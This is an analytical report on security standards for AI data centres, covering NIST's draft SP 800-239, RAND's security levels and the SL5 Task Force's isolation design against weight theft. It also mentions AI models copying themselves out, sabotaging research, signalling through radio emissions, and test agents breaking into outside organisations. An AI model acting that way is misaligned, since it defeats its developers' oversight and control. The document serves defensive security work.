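ISO, IEC and ITU held an International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, when Study Group 17 was about to consider the cloud platform proposal. ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards* reports more than 300 participants from 65 countries. In the Seoul Statement, the three organisations promised to consider AI's effects on society when writing standards, better understand how standards affect human rights, involve a wider range of people, and work with companies on training.

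None of these commitments concerns data centres. The statement also didn't change how any of the organisations approves a text, or settle which of them should write which standard. It may affect who is invited to future committees, but that will depend on what each organisation does with its rules and money.

Anyone can search the AI Standards Exchange Database, launched in July 2025, for standards in force and projects in progress. The three organisations built it with the engineering association IEEE, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the Alan Turing Institute's AI Standards Hub. It opened with more than 700 entries and, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), had over 800 by March 2026.

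A drafter at ITU can now use the database to find a competing ISO project in minutes, if someone has entered it. ETSI was not among the founding partners, so the specification closest to X.sr-AIcp could be missing. At the launch, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that governments and companies are often confused by the number of standards, some of which may overlap. Finding an overlap doesn't remove it, and Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025) notes that the organisations still needed ways to prevent duplication. A steering committee of the contributors oversees the database, but the launch plans gave it no power to stop a project.

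### The plenipotentiary conference of November 2026

ITU's member states hold a conference every four years to set its strategy and budget and elect its leaders. In June 2026, a few months after ITU's secretariat asked for extra money for AI, EU governments agreed their position for the next one, in Doha. The Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) supports ITU's work on AI within its mandate, but calls on it to avoid duplicating other organisations' work and opposes any increase, even for inflation, in the unit used to set members' contributions.

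The conference ended on 27 November. Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the formal record of the conference's decisions. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) lists the agreed priorities, including that ITU should promote secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards and help developing countries build skills. The announced priorities support Study Group 17's work on AI security in general terms, but they don't mention AI data centres or any of the drafts.

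Governments also arrived divided over how far ITU should be involved in running the internet, and the closing announcement doesn't explain how they settled their proposals on this. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts, so the public can't yet compare the exact wording on AI with the announcement.

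## The US draft guidance on AI data centre security

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, and no foreign government has a vote on what it publishes, but organisations in many countries use its security documents. NIST posts them free of charge and has no copyright in them inside the United States. It usually publishes a draft first and takes comments from anyone, including foreign companies and governments. The federal government is also a large customer, and a cloud company that has arranged its controls around NIST's list to win federal work has good reason to show the same list to its other customers.

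### Whom NIST can bind

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes NIST responsible for minimum security requirements for federal information systems. These requirements bind federal agencies and the contractors that run systems for them. An agency rates each system low, moderate or high according to how much harm a breach could do, then starts from the matching baseline of controls. The controls come from a catalogue, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, which has more than a thousand entries in 20 families.

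The law does not cover national security systems, such as those that hold classified intelligence, unless the officials in charge of them agree. Those officials have chosen to use the SP 800-53 catalogue, but with their own baselines. Private companies, including developers that train their own models in their own buildings, do not have to follow NIST guidance unless a contract or another rule requires it.

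### From the Action Plan to the July draft

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. It put the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST in charge of writing them, with help from industry. IAPS, an AI policy research institute, pointed out that the plan did not specify what the standards should contain.

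The recommendation appears under a heading about data centres for military and intelligence use, which must withstand the most capable state attackers. Most such systems fall outside NIST's ordinary authority. NIST's eventual draft, SP 800-239, cites the plan's mandate but applies it to AI data centres in general, and says its guidance doesn't cover national security systems without approval. The civilian part of the work is therefore public, but outsiders can't tell how much progress the defence and intelligence agencies have made on theirs.

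Two parts of NIST wrote the draft: the Information Technology Laboratory, which publishes the SP 800 series, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. According to the House Science Committee (2026), CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and got its new name and duties in June 2025. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

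NIST held an online workshop on 22 and 23 July 2026 with the Defense Department's supercomputing programme. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* describes the workshop as part of an effort to develop standards and hear what the community needs. NIST's agenda lists speakers from AWS, Cisco and Qualcomm. RAND presented a standard for the third of its five security levels, and the private SL5 Task Force presented an overlay for the fifth. Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI spoke about a framework for an AI data centre security standard, apparently separate from the draft he had written with Yang Guo.

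The draft came out on 27 July, four days after the workshop ended, so the discussion can't have changed it much. The main chance to influence the text was the comment period, which closed on 25 September. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein urged companies to ask for flexibility. It also noted that the draft describes responsibility as shared between operators, customers and model owners but gives operators most of the work. Wiley Rein helps clients write such comments, so it had an interest in recommending them, but an operator like the invented Tarnholt would probably agree that the draft puts most of the work on operators.

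NIST does not appear to have published the comments or a revised draft. According to the draft, comments are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone who wants to read them may have to file a request.

NIST's later work has focused on incidents. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for cases where AI agents get round their operators' controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers should watch for unexpected activity, confirm containment before agents resume work, and notify the government. NIST also plans to update its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says related guidance would cover supporting infrastructure, which could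 include data centres.

### Four zones and a comparison with supercomputers

SP 800-239 begins with scientific supercomputers because NIST had already described them. Guo (2024), in *NIST HPC Security Working Group*, explained that supercomputer centres run different applications under different rules, keep some security information secret and often work in isolation. This made it hard for them to share solutions. NIST responded with a common description of the parts of a supercomputer, published as SP 800-223, *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024). The new draft keeps that document's four zones and describes what AI changes in each.

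| Zone | Its job in a supercomputer | What an AI data centre adds |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Checks users and administrators, and moves data in and out | A gateway that handles requests to finished models and can filter and log them |
| Management | Configures machines, schedules jobs and keeps records | Much more monitoring, including of prompts and of who opens which model |
| Computing | Runs one job across many machines | Densely packed accelerators, low-precision arithmetic and a large stock of AI software |
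| Data storage | Keeps very large datasets | Cheap "object" storage for raw text, images and video, plus live links to outside data |

The access zone changes most, because a supercomputer usually serves researchers the centre knows by name, while a model may take requests from millions of strangers.

The draft treats low-precision arithmetic as a way to save time, memory and power, but storing weights at low precision also makes a model easier to steal, because there is less data to copy. A physicist may store each number in 64 bits, while AI developers increasingly use 8. A model with a trillion weights takes up 8 terabytes at 64 bits per weight and 1 terabyte at 8 bits.

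For high-security sites, the draft mentions limiting how fast data can leave. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the 1-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, copying it would take more than nine days, which gives monitoring staff a chance to notice. Text answers are small, so the slower connection could still serve several thousand users at once, but it would be too slow for customers who want images or video.

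### How the threats combine

The draft lists its threats separately, but some are more serious together. Suppose Tarnholt rents whole servers to customers, who get direct control of the hardware. A customer could plant malicious code in a server's start-up firmware, end the contract and wait for Tarnholt to give the server to somebody else. Guo and Tomlinson name this direct control as one of two ways to reach the firmware. The other is through the baseboard management controller, which an attacker may enter by a badly protected interface before moving on to the main system.

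When an operator rents out fractions of an accelerator, a customer may escape from its own virtual machine, infer what another customer is doing from the shared hardware, or deliberately make the machine run hot. The draft describes a "trust dilemma" among three parties. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to worry about code from both.

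Suppliers can introduce a weakness before any customer arrives, through software or hardware with a hidden back door. Developers save money by starting from other people's trained models and datasets, but Guo and Tomlinson report a significant increase in malicious models on sites such as Hugging Face. They also emphasise how quickly insiders with legitimate access can copy very large amounts of data.

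Some developers now train one model across several sites. The draft warns that connecting data centres in this way exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, and gives the example of Microsoft, which links its data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables. The example doesn't fit the warning very well, because Microsoft uses these cables instead of the public internet, though they still run for hundreds of miles outside the data centres' secured grounds.

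The draft doesn't rank these threats by likelihood or damage, so it gives an operator with a limited budget little help in deciding where to start. It also reads like a first draft. For example, it states that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018, without giving the unit.

### The proposed solutions

Section 4 of the draft lists six groups of measures and describes the list as incomplete. Two of the groups are in some tension. Under "zero trust", the operator assumes that somebody has already broken in, and checks every user, device and program at each request for access. Confidential computing and hardware "roots of trust" (fixed components that verify software before it runs) require the operator to trust certain chips completely. An operator can combine the two, but researchers who could open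 the server have extracted keys from such chips with cheap equipment.

The draft also calls for a person to approve critical actions. Its example is deploying a model, where a rushed team might release the wrong version. Tarnholt could also require approval for any export of a complete checkpoint, which would do more to prevent theft than approving deployments.

The draft suggests keeping long training runs going by recomputing only the part of a step that a fault destroyed, instead of returning to the last checkpoint. It also recommends building checks into a data centre from the start and reporting the results continuously, so that users, operators and exporters can trust them. Exporters have no other role in the draft, and NIST may have included them because US chip export rules can also impose security conditions.

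| Threat | What section 4 offers | What Tarnholt still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware | A hardware root of trust | What to do with a server that fails the check |
| Management controllers | Nothing specific to them | Whether they get a separate network |
| Shared accelerators | Confidential computing and monitoring | Whether to share chips at all, and how to clear their memory |
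| Suppliers | Zero trust and checks on software before it runs | Which suppliers to accept and how to test their parts |
| Insiders | Repeated checks, logs and human approval | Which actions need a second person |
| Training across sites | Nothing specific to it | How to encrypt and guard the connections |

NIST leaves the perimeter, building, operational technology, supply chain and staff to a "correlative initiative". The July workshop had sessions on most of these subjects, but NIST doesn't appear to have published a companion draft yet. SP 800-239 describes the threats from suppliers and insiders but leaves most of the safeguards for later.

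### What an operator can do with an analysis

Tarnholt can already use the draft to map its network. Its engineers could assign every machine to a zone, mark each connection between zones and ask who needs it. They might find that a customer login server can reach the management controllers. The draft explains why that is dangerous, which could be enough to persuade a finance director to pay for a separate network. The list of threats is also useful for questioning suppliers or designing a new hall.

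Tarnholt can't tell from the draft when it has done enough. The draft says that monitoring should be extensive, but not how many months of logs to keep or how soon somebody must read an alarm. An auditor would have nothing to check, so an operator that advertises "compliance with SP 800-239" is claiming something that doesn't exist. The draft contains no baseline in NIST's sense, although the law firm Wiley Rein wrote that it provides "baselines" and practices that operators should implement. Lawyers advise clients on what a regulator or court may one day expect, so companies may start to treat the draft as a set of duties before NIST has written any.

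### Turning a control into an overlay

NIST usually adapts its general controls to a specialised system through an overlay, which modifies a baseline set of controls. In May 2026, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final supercomputer overlay, SP 800-234. It starts from the moderate baseline of 287 controls and enhancements and adds guidance or explanation to 60 of them. The rest are unchanged, which is sensible because a supercomputer centre needs to train staff and remove old accounts like any other organisation.

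Control SI-3, on malicious code, shows why some of SP 800-53 needs adapting. The control, which is in all three baselines, requires an organisation to look for malware where files enter and leave the system, keep the scanner up to date, and scan files from outside as people download, open or run them. It also requires regular scans of the whole system at an interval each organisation sets. An ordinary office might choose weekly scans without much thought.

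Tarnholt stores 20 petabytes of training data and checkpoints. A scanner that reads 10 gigabytes per second would need 23 days to scan them, so it could not complete a weekly scan. Running the scanner on the accelerator servers would also delay training runs, and customers would notice the delay.

An overlay in the style of SP 800-234 could deal with this through the following guidance (the wording of the actual overlay may differ):

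1. Scan every incoming file on the data transfer servers in the access zone, before it reaches the main storage.
2. Scan stored files when they change, and check a sample of the rest each week.
3. Don't run the scanner on computing servers during a job. Rebuild those servers from a clean, digitally signed copy of their software between jobs.

The purpose of SI-3 is unchanged, and an auditor can still check that it is met by asking for the transfer servers' scan records and the signatures of the clean copies. Without the overlay, the auditor might record the missing scanner as a failure, or Tarnholt might install one and lose customers.

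An AI data centre would also need safeguards for model files, because some common formats can run code when opened and an ordinary virus scanner may not detect malicious code in them. An AI overlay could require operators to convert downloaded models to a format that holds only numbers, or to open them first on an isolated machine.

The choice of baseline will matter more than any single control. NIST's moderate baseline is for systems whose failure would do serious harm, and its high baseline is for those whose failure would do severe or catastrophic harm. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends the high baseline for AI training. NIST plans in its draft to build on SP 800-234, and if it simply extends that document, it will start from the moderate baseline. That would be hard to reconcile with the Action Plan's call for defences against the most capable states.

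NIST is separately writing Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, which apply SP 800-53 to uses of AI such as chat assistants, predictive models and agents. An operator that runs agents in its own data centre could need one of these overlays for the agents and a future data centre overlay for the machines they run on.

NIST's supercomputer work gives some idea of the timetable. NIST published its final analysis in February 2024. The draft overlay followed in May 2025, and NIST extended the comment period to August, according to its *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* page. The final overlay came out 27 months after the analysis. If NIST finished SP 800-239 early in 2027 and took as long again, AI data centres would have an overlay in 2029. NIST could move faster this time because it has a finished overlay to adapt and the White House wants results.

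### Who uses NIST's texts

No federal contract is known to require SP 800-239, and little in it could be turned into a contract clause. The older documents are well established in procurement. A company that sells cloud services to federal agencies normally needs authorisation under FedRAMP, a programme that checks services against baselines drawn from SP 800-53. In 2025 Google announced authorisation at the high level for its Gemini assistant. This authorisation is evidence about the security of the service that handles federal data, but not about the security of the cluster where Google trained the model.

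Defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information must follow SP 800-171, a shorter list of requirements derived from the moderate baseline. In 2019, more than a year after the rule took effect, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the contractors it audited weren't implementing the requirements consistently. Since November 2025 the department has been phasing in a certification scheme, because it no longer wanted to rely on contractors' own assurances that they complied. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to draw on NIST's publications.

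Evidence from the Energy Department is thinner. Six of the supercomputer overlay's 17 authors came from its laboratories, which are likely to use what they helped to write. Guo and Tomlinson report that the supercomputing community has received the overlay well, but Guo led the work on both documents, and a good reception doesn't show how many people use it. In 2025 the department also chose four of its sites for private AI data centres. An order by President Biden would have required developers leasing federal land to follow security standards, including for model weights. President Trump revoked it in July 2025, the same month his Action Plan called for new standards.

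Canada has based its government's security controls on SP 800-53, and Japan's defence ministry modelled its rules for contractors on SP 800-171, though neither country is obliged to follow NIST. They have mostly adopted its general catalogues, and no foreign regulator appears to be using the AI data centre draft yet. At the July workshop, Tom Green of the University of Bristol described how his university protects a large AI supercomputer using a framework from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Allied countries with their own security agencies may see no need for the American draft.

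### An American agency with an open process

The Action Plan gives foreign readers reason for suspicion. It says that the United States must drive worldwide adoption of American AI systems, hardware and standards, and proposes exporting them together in packages that meet US-approved security requirements. The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. Because NIST takes such instructions, it can't promise that its next revision will be free of politics.

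The usual answer is that NIST works in public. The National Security Agency appears to have weakened one of NIST's random number generators, but outside researchers could find the flaw because NIST had published the design. NIST's best-known encryption standard, AES, came from two Belgians who won an open competition. Little in SP 800-239 would favour the US government at a foreign operator's expense. Its example products are nearly all American, so an operator with Huawei chips would learn less from it, but every operator benefits from checking its firmware. A government that dislikes a recommendation can also delete it from its own version.

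All 17 people who wrote the supercomputer overlay worked for American institutions. Foreign standards bodies can comment, but NIST decides which comments to accept, and those bodies cannot vote on the result. This process would not satisfy the World Trade Organization's openness principle. The weakness is tolerable as long as a country can copy the text and change it. It becomes serious if the country has to follow NIST's current version to obtain chips, because it would then be bound by revisions on which it had no vote.

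## A private standard for resisting state attackers

The White House's action plan called for AI data centres that can withstand the most capable state attackers, but NIST's draft doesn't specify what such a site would need. The SL5 Task Force, a private group with no legal powers, has published a detailed attempt to define those requirements. Its name comes from the highest level of RAND's scale for protecting model weights.

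### Five levels, each with its attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five groups by skill, money and staff, and defines a security level for each. For example, a system is at security level 3 (SL3) if it can probably stop the three least capable groups.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that first appear here |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
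| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

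The same states can appear in the last two rows, depending on how much effort they put into an operation. SL4 covers operations that a leading country can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful it cares about most. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5. It says systems at the first four levels can "likely" stop their attackers, but a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

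To decide which safeguards belong at which level, the researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. They asked experts to score each method from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each group of attackers. A safeguard generally starts at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the method it blocks. For example, if the experts scored reading stray radio emissions 1 for the first three groups and 3 for the fourth, protection against it would start at SL4, which is where RAND put it. Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for the first three groups but feasible for at least one of the others, so a company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against them.

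The resulting lists of safeguards, called benchmarks, are estimates of the least an operator must do to achieve the result that each level describes. An operator could implement every item in the SL4 benchmark and still have its model stolen. The estimates are also less certain at higher levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

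### The question a certificate leaves open

A developer choosing between Tarnholt and a competitor may want to know whether a criminal gang with a bribed technician could steal its model. The developer can't tell from an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, because each operator chooses which attackers to plan for, but it can tell from an operator's claim to be at SL3, if that claim is true.

RAND notes that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels so that each organisation can set its own requirements. It considers this reasonable when an organisation mainly risks its own money, but a problem when theft would also harm outsiders.

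It is also harder to meet an attacker-based level by narrowing its scope. Tarnholt can get a certificate that excludes the accelerator hall, but its security level has to cover even a forgotten copy of the weights, because a thief would go for that copy. For the same reason, spending more on firewalls doesn't make up for a weak door.

Nobody checks whether companies meet the scale's levels, which is a serious gap in the scale itself. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It set no rules for auditors and offers no certificate, so a buyer has only a company's word that it is at SL3.

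### From a scale to a draft standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project that began in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, hosts it, and Lisa Thiergart and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, lead it. One of the leaders described a group of about 40 people working quietly in a talk that May, *Security* (2025). By March 2026 the task force reported 100 people in its technical track alone, including security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and people from companies that rent out data centre space. A separate executive track of security leaders advises them.

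The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It isn't asking them to operate at SL5 now. But building a shielded hall or redesigning a chip takes longer than six months, so a laboratory that starts this work only when it needs SL5 will be too late. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, laboratories on their present course will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

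Version 0.1 of the standard therefore covers only what takes years to prepare. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, present it as a partial overlay of 43 controls on NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Later versions are planned to add the rest, starting from the US Defense Department's rules for cloud services that hold secret information.

The draft is meant to resist an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public knowledge. It covers more than RAND's scale, which considered only the copying of weights. The task force also wants to protect research methods, the data that goes into a model and its answers, and to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

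### A network with no way out

In the draft, all work on protected models takes place on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The network may include several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

A laboratory can't sell access to a model over such a network. RAND had assumed that frontier models must be available online, and it called for more research into how a company could serve customers and still meet SL5. The task force avoids this problem by focusing mainly on a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, which it argues would get more value from using the model internally than from serving customers. If that is wrong, few companies will want to build this network, even if it is well designed.

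The network contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated areas for the machines that handle the weights directly. Training, fine-tuning and running a protected model happen there, along with research into its inner workings. Only code that staff have tested and digitally signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write or try out code there interactively. Experiments that a model designs for itself run on confined machines in the wider network. Each enclave must fit within a single facility.

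This arrangement lets researchers work quickly only if their work doesn't use the weights. A researcher who studies a model's internal workings by changing a line of code every few minutes would have to wait for each change to be tested and signed.

### Twenty-three days to steal a model

The draft requires hardware that caps how fast data can leave an enclave. The cap should hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. Suppose that Tarnholt holds a model with 2 terabytes of weights and limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second. The time a thief needs is the size divided by the rate:

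2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days.

Even then, the thief has only moved the model into the wider network, which is also cut off from the outside. Removing it from there would take another breach, such as somebody carrying a disk out.

The result depends on several assumptions.

| What changes | Data to move | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 TB | 1 MB/s | 23 days |
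| The thief uses a tenth of the channel to avoid notice | 2 TB | 0.1 MB/s | 231 days |
| The thief first shrinks the weights from 16 bits each to 4 | 0.5 TB | 1 MB/s | 6 days |
| Four enclaves hold the same model, and the thief takes a quarter from each | 2 TB | 4 MB/s | 6 days |
| The model is smaller | 0.3 TB | 1 MB/s | 3.5 days |
| The thief wants a written description of the training method | 10 MB | 1 MB/s | 10 seconds |

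The fifth row is realistic. The weights of a frontier model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if a model is much larger than its legitimate output, and they require other controls if it isn't. Each organisation must set its own cap to suit its models and the attackers it expects.

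At about four bytes per token (the word fragments that language models produce), the capped channel can carry 250,000 tokens a second, enough for 5,000 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each. The draft suggests deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the text, the same channel could serve ten times as many agents.

Those answers are valuable too. In 23 days the channel could carry about 500 billion tokens, more than enough to train an imitation of the model. The cap does little against this kind of distillation, so the operator has to rely on isolating the outer network and monitoring what the agents send.

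The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to research methods, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. A thief who learned two years' worth of improvements could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computation. The main defence is to divide the research so that few people know all of it, but this also stops colleagues from helping each other.

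RAND includes hardware limits on output at SL4, but reports a "heated debate" about them among the experts it consulted. Some thought the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others expected them to hamper legitimate users without stopping thieves.

### What the cap does to distributed training

Developers who train one model at several sites must combine the training results from each site. In simple schemes, each exchange is about as large as the model. If Tarnholt trained its 2-terabyte model at two sites, one exchange would take 23 days at the capped rate. At 30 seconds per training step, that is long enough for about 67,000 steps. Compressing the exchange a hundredfold would cut the time to under six hours, or 667 steps.

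The draft forbids all direct network links between enclaves, and transfers above the cap must travel on encrypted disks. It gives a speculative example in which a courier carries the updates once a day for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for good attempts. Each site would then train alone for 2,880 steps between exchanges. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models with an exchange about every 500 steps, so a daily courier isn't absurd, but 2,880 steps is a much longer gap and the models here are thousands of times larger.

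A laboratory could avoid all this by training at one very large site, but it would need enough electricity there, and a single drone strike could reach all its accelerators.

### Walls, chips, people and suppliers

Thiergart and colleagues draw on ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where staff handle their most sensitive secrets, for their building requirements. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous enclosure, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Visitors pass through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can follow someone else in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. If secrets are left out in the open, guards must reach an alarm within five minutes.

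Machines in the enclaves also go into shielded racks that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The draft's unusual second reason for the shielding is that an advanced model might learn to signal to the outside by varying its machine's emissions.

The accelerator requirements go further than ETSI's. Links between accelerators must be encrypted, and each accelerator must run only signed code, resist physical tampering and be able to block the server from accessing its memory. The draft reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for some of this protection, and that manufacturers of commercial chips don't claim their products resist physical attack. It also describes how an intruder could leak the weights by running individually approved operations in a particular order. Researchers have proposed having the chip check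 the sequence, but the task force doesn't yet know whether this would work for normal training.

Chip makers have to include such features before they finalise a design, so buyers must ask for them years ahead. Chip makers will probably listen to a laboratory that spends billions on chips, but probably not to a company of Tarnholt's size, which will have to hope that larger customers ask for the same features.

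Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances, and investigators interview candidates for the top two levels, as well as the candidates' referees. Staff at higher levels must report foreign contacts and travel, and those at the highest level accept restrictions that apply after they leave the job. Only staff at the highest level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and they must always do so in pairs. Two people, including at least one from that level, must approve an operation on the weights.

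The task force mostly relies on existing NIST guidance for suppliers. A laboratory should keep an inventory of its suppliers, pass its requirements down to their subcontractors, and inspect important parts, for instance with X-rays. It should also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The draft treats training data as another supply that may contain something harmful. A laboratory should hold all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it, and people should review at least a sample of what the software flags.

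### Questions the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough, since it has no access to intelligence files and some states restrict how closely an employer may watch its employees. The laboratories may need classified contracts or a new law. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, wants the US government more deeply involved and, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, facilities and staff vetting.

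The second problem is harmful data. The draft requires laboratories to screen for text or images designed to corrupt a model, but acknowledges that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. Nobody can yet meet this requirement, and the draft calls for laboratories to fund research in the meantime.

The third question is whether any long-distance link can be safe from a state attacker, even with two encryption devices. If none can, the ban on large transfers between enclaves has to stay, and splitting a training run between sites may become impractical.

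The draft also postpones safeguards designed for models that act against their developers. It recognises that such a model could sabotage research or copy itself out, and compares it to a malicious employee. Many defences would restrain such a model as well as a spy, including an isolated network, a cap on outgoing data, and enclaves in which a model can't run unsigned code. But the design also lets protected models write and run experiments in the wider network with less human review. The task force published the draft in March 2026, a few months before several developers disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. Those agents could reach the internet, which the draft would have prevented, but the incidents make the postponed safeguards look more urgent.

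The draft also lets a laboratory decide which of its models need protection, how high to set the cap and which part of the intelligence agencies' building rules to follow. The laboratory's own chief security officer or site security manager then approves the building. The task force lists this approval arrangement as an open question too. In a government facility, the official who approves a secure room doesn't work for the company that wants to use it.

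### Experts without a vote

The draft's acknowledgements list 19 people, and the list was still incomplete at publication. They include Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; and Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency. These people have much of the expertise that open committees struggle to attract, which is a good reason to take the draft seriously.

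The list of people thanked in the draft isn't evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic will follow it. Thiergart and colleagues say that being named doesn't necessarily mean that someone endorses everything in the document, let alone that their employer does. Stuckey's involvement, for example, doesn't mean that his company has agreed to pay for a shielded hall. Four of the 19 people work at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, but those with a Google background have all left the company, and nobody is listed as an employee of Meta or xAI. Some of those thanked run businesses that sell hardware security or confidential computing, so they may gain from what the draft requires.

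The draft also does not independently confirm RAND's scale. Clinton, Phil Venables (former security chief at Google Cloud) and Vijay Bolina (former security chief at Google DeepMind) appear in the acknowledgements of both documents.

The process is weak by the World Trade Organization's principles. No country has a vote, the draft includes no procedure for settling objections, and the task force writes on its web page about helping US laboratories. The technical references are also mostly American. A French operator could build the walls but couldn't easily buy the NSA-certified encryption devices that are the draft's preferred option where the government cooperates. How to screen people who aren't US citizens is still an open question. The task force does publish its text and its doubts, and it invites comments from anyone, though it hasn't said how it will answer them.

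This may be enough for a voluntary design aimed at a handful of laboratories, which can hire their own experts to judge it and ignore it if they dislike it. A government that made the draft a condition of buying chips would have to justify it much more fully, especially to foreign companies that had no part in writing it.

### Who uses the levels

Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale most directly. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, which sets out its plans for handling dangerous capabilities, recommends protection in line with SL2 for models that could seriously help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. The task force designed its SL5 standard for that last case, one level above Google DeepMind's recommendation. Google DeepMind's levels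 are recommendations for the whole industry, and the company has said that whether it adopts them may depend on what others do.

Anthropic has its own scale, which is easy to confuse with RAND's. In May 2025 it applied its "ASL-3" protections to the model Claude Opus 4. These aim to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers but not sophisticated insiders, whereas RAND's SL3 is meant to cover insiders. The protections included preliminary limits on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold Anthropic's model weights, so a version of the task force's most distinctive control was in use before the draft appeared. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it gave SL5, which RAND considers not currently possible, as an example of a safeguard that one company may be unable to provide alone.

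OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes types of security controls instead of naming a RAND level. In August 2025 xAI said its security was sufficient to keep a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. The statement specifies a type of attacker, as the EU also asks developers to do in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, but not how xAI tested the claim.

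Laboratories have set security targets, but there is little outside evidence of what they have achieved. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) stated that no company then met SL3, but gave no assessment to support this, and laboratories have since spent two years working on security. No outside assessor appears to have published a finding that a named laboratory has reached SL3 or above. Developers hire auditors and people to attack their systems, but they have good reasons not to publish the weaknesses found.

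No laboratory appears to have announced that it will follow the SL5 draft either. The nearest thing to adoption is a set of trials. A profile by MATS, a research training programme, describes Thiergart's group as a technology laboratory that is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. These trials could show how much working inside the enclaves slows research, which developers will want to know before they pay to build them.

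## G7, OECD and AI summit commitments on security

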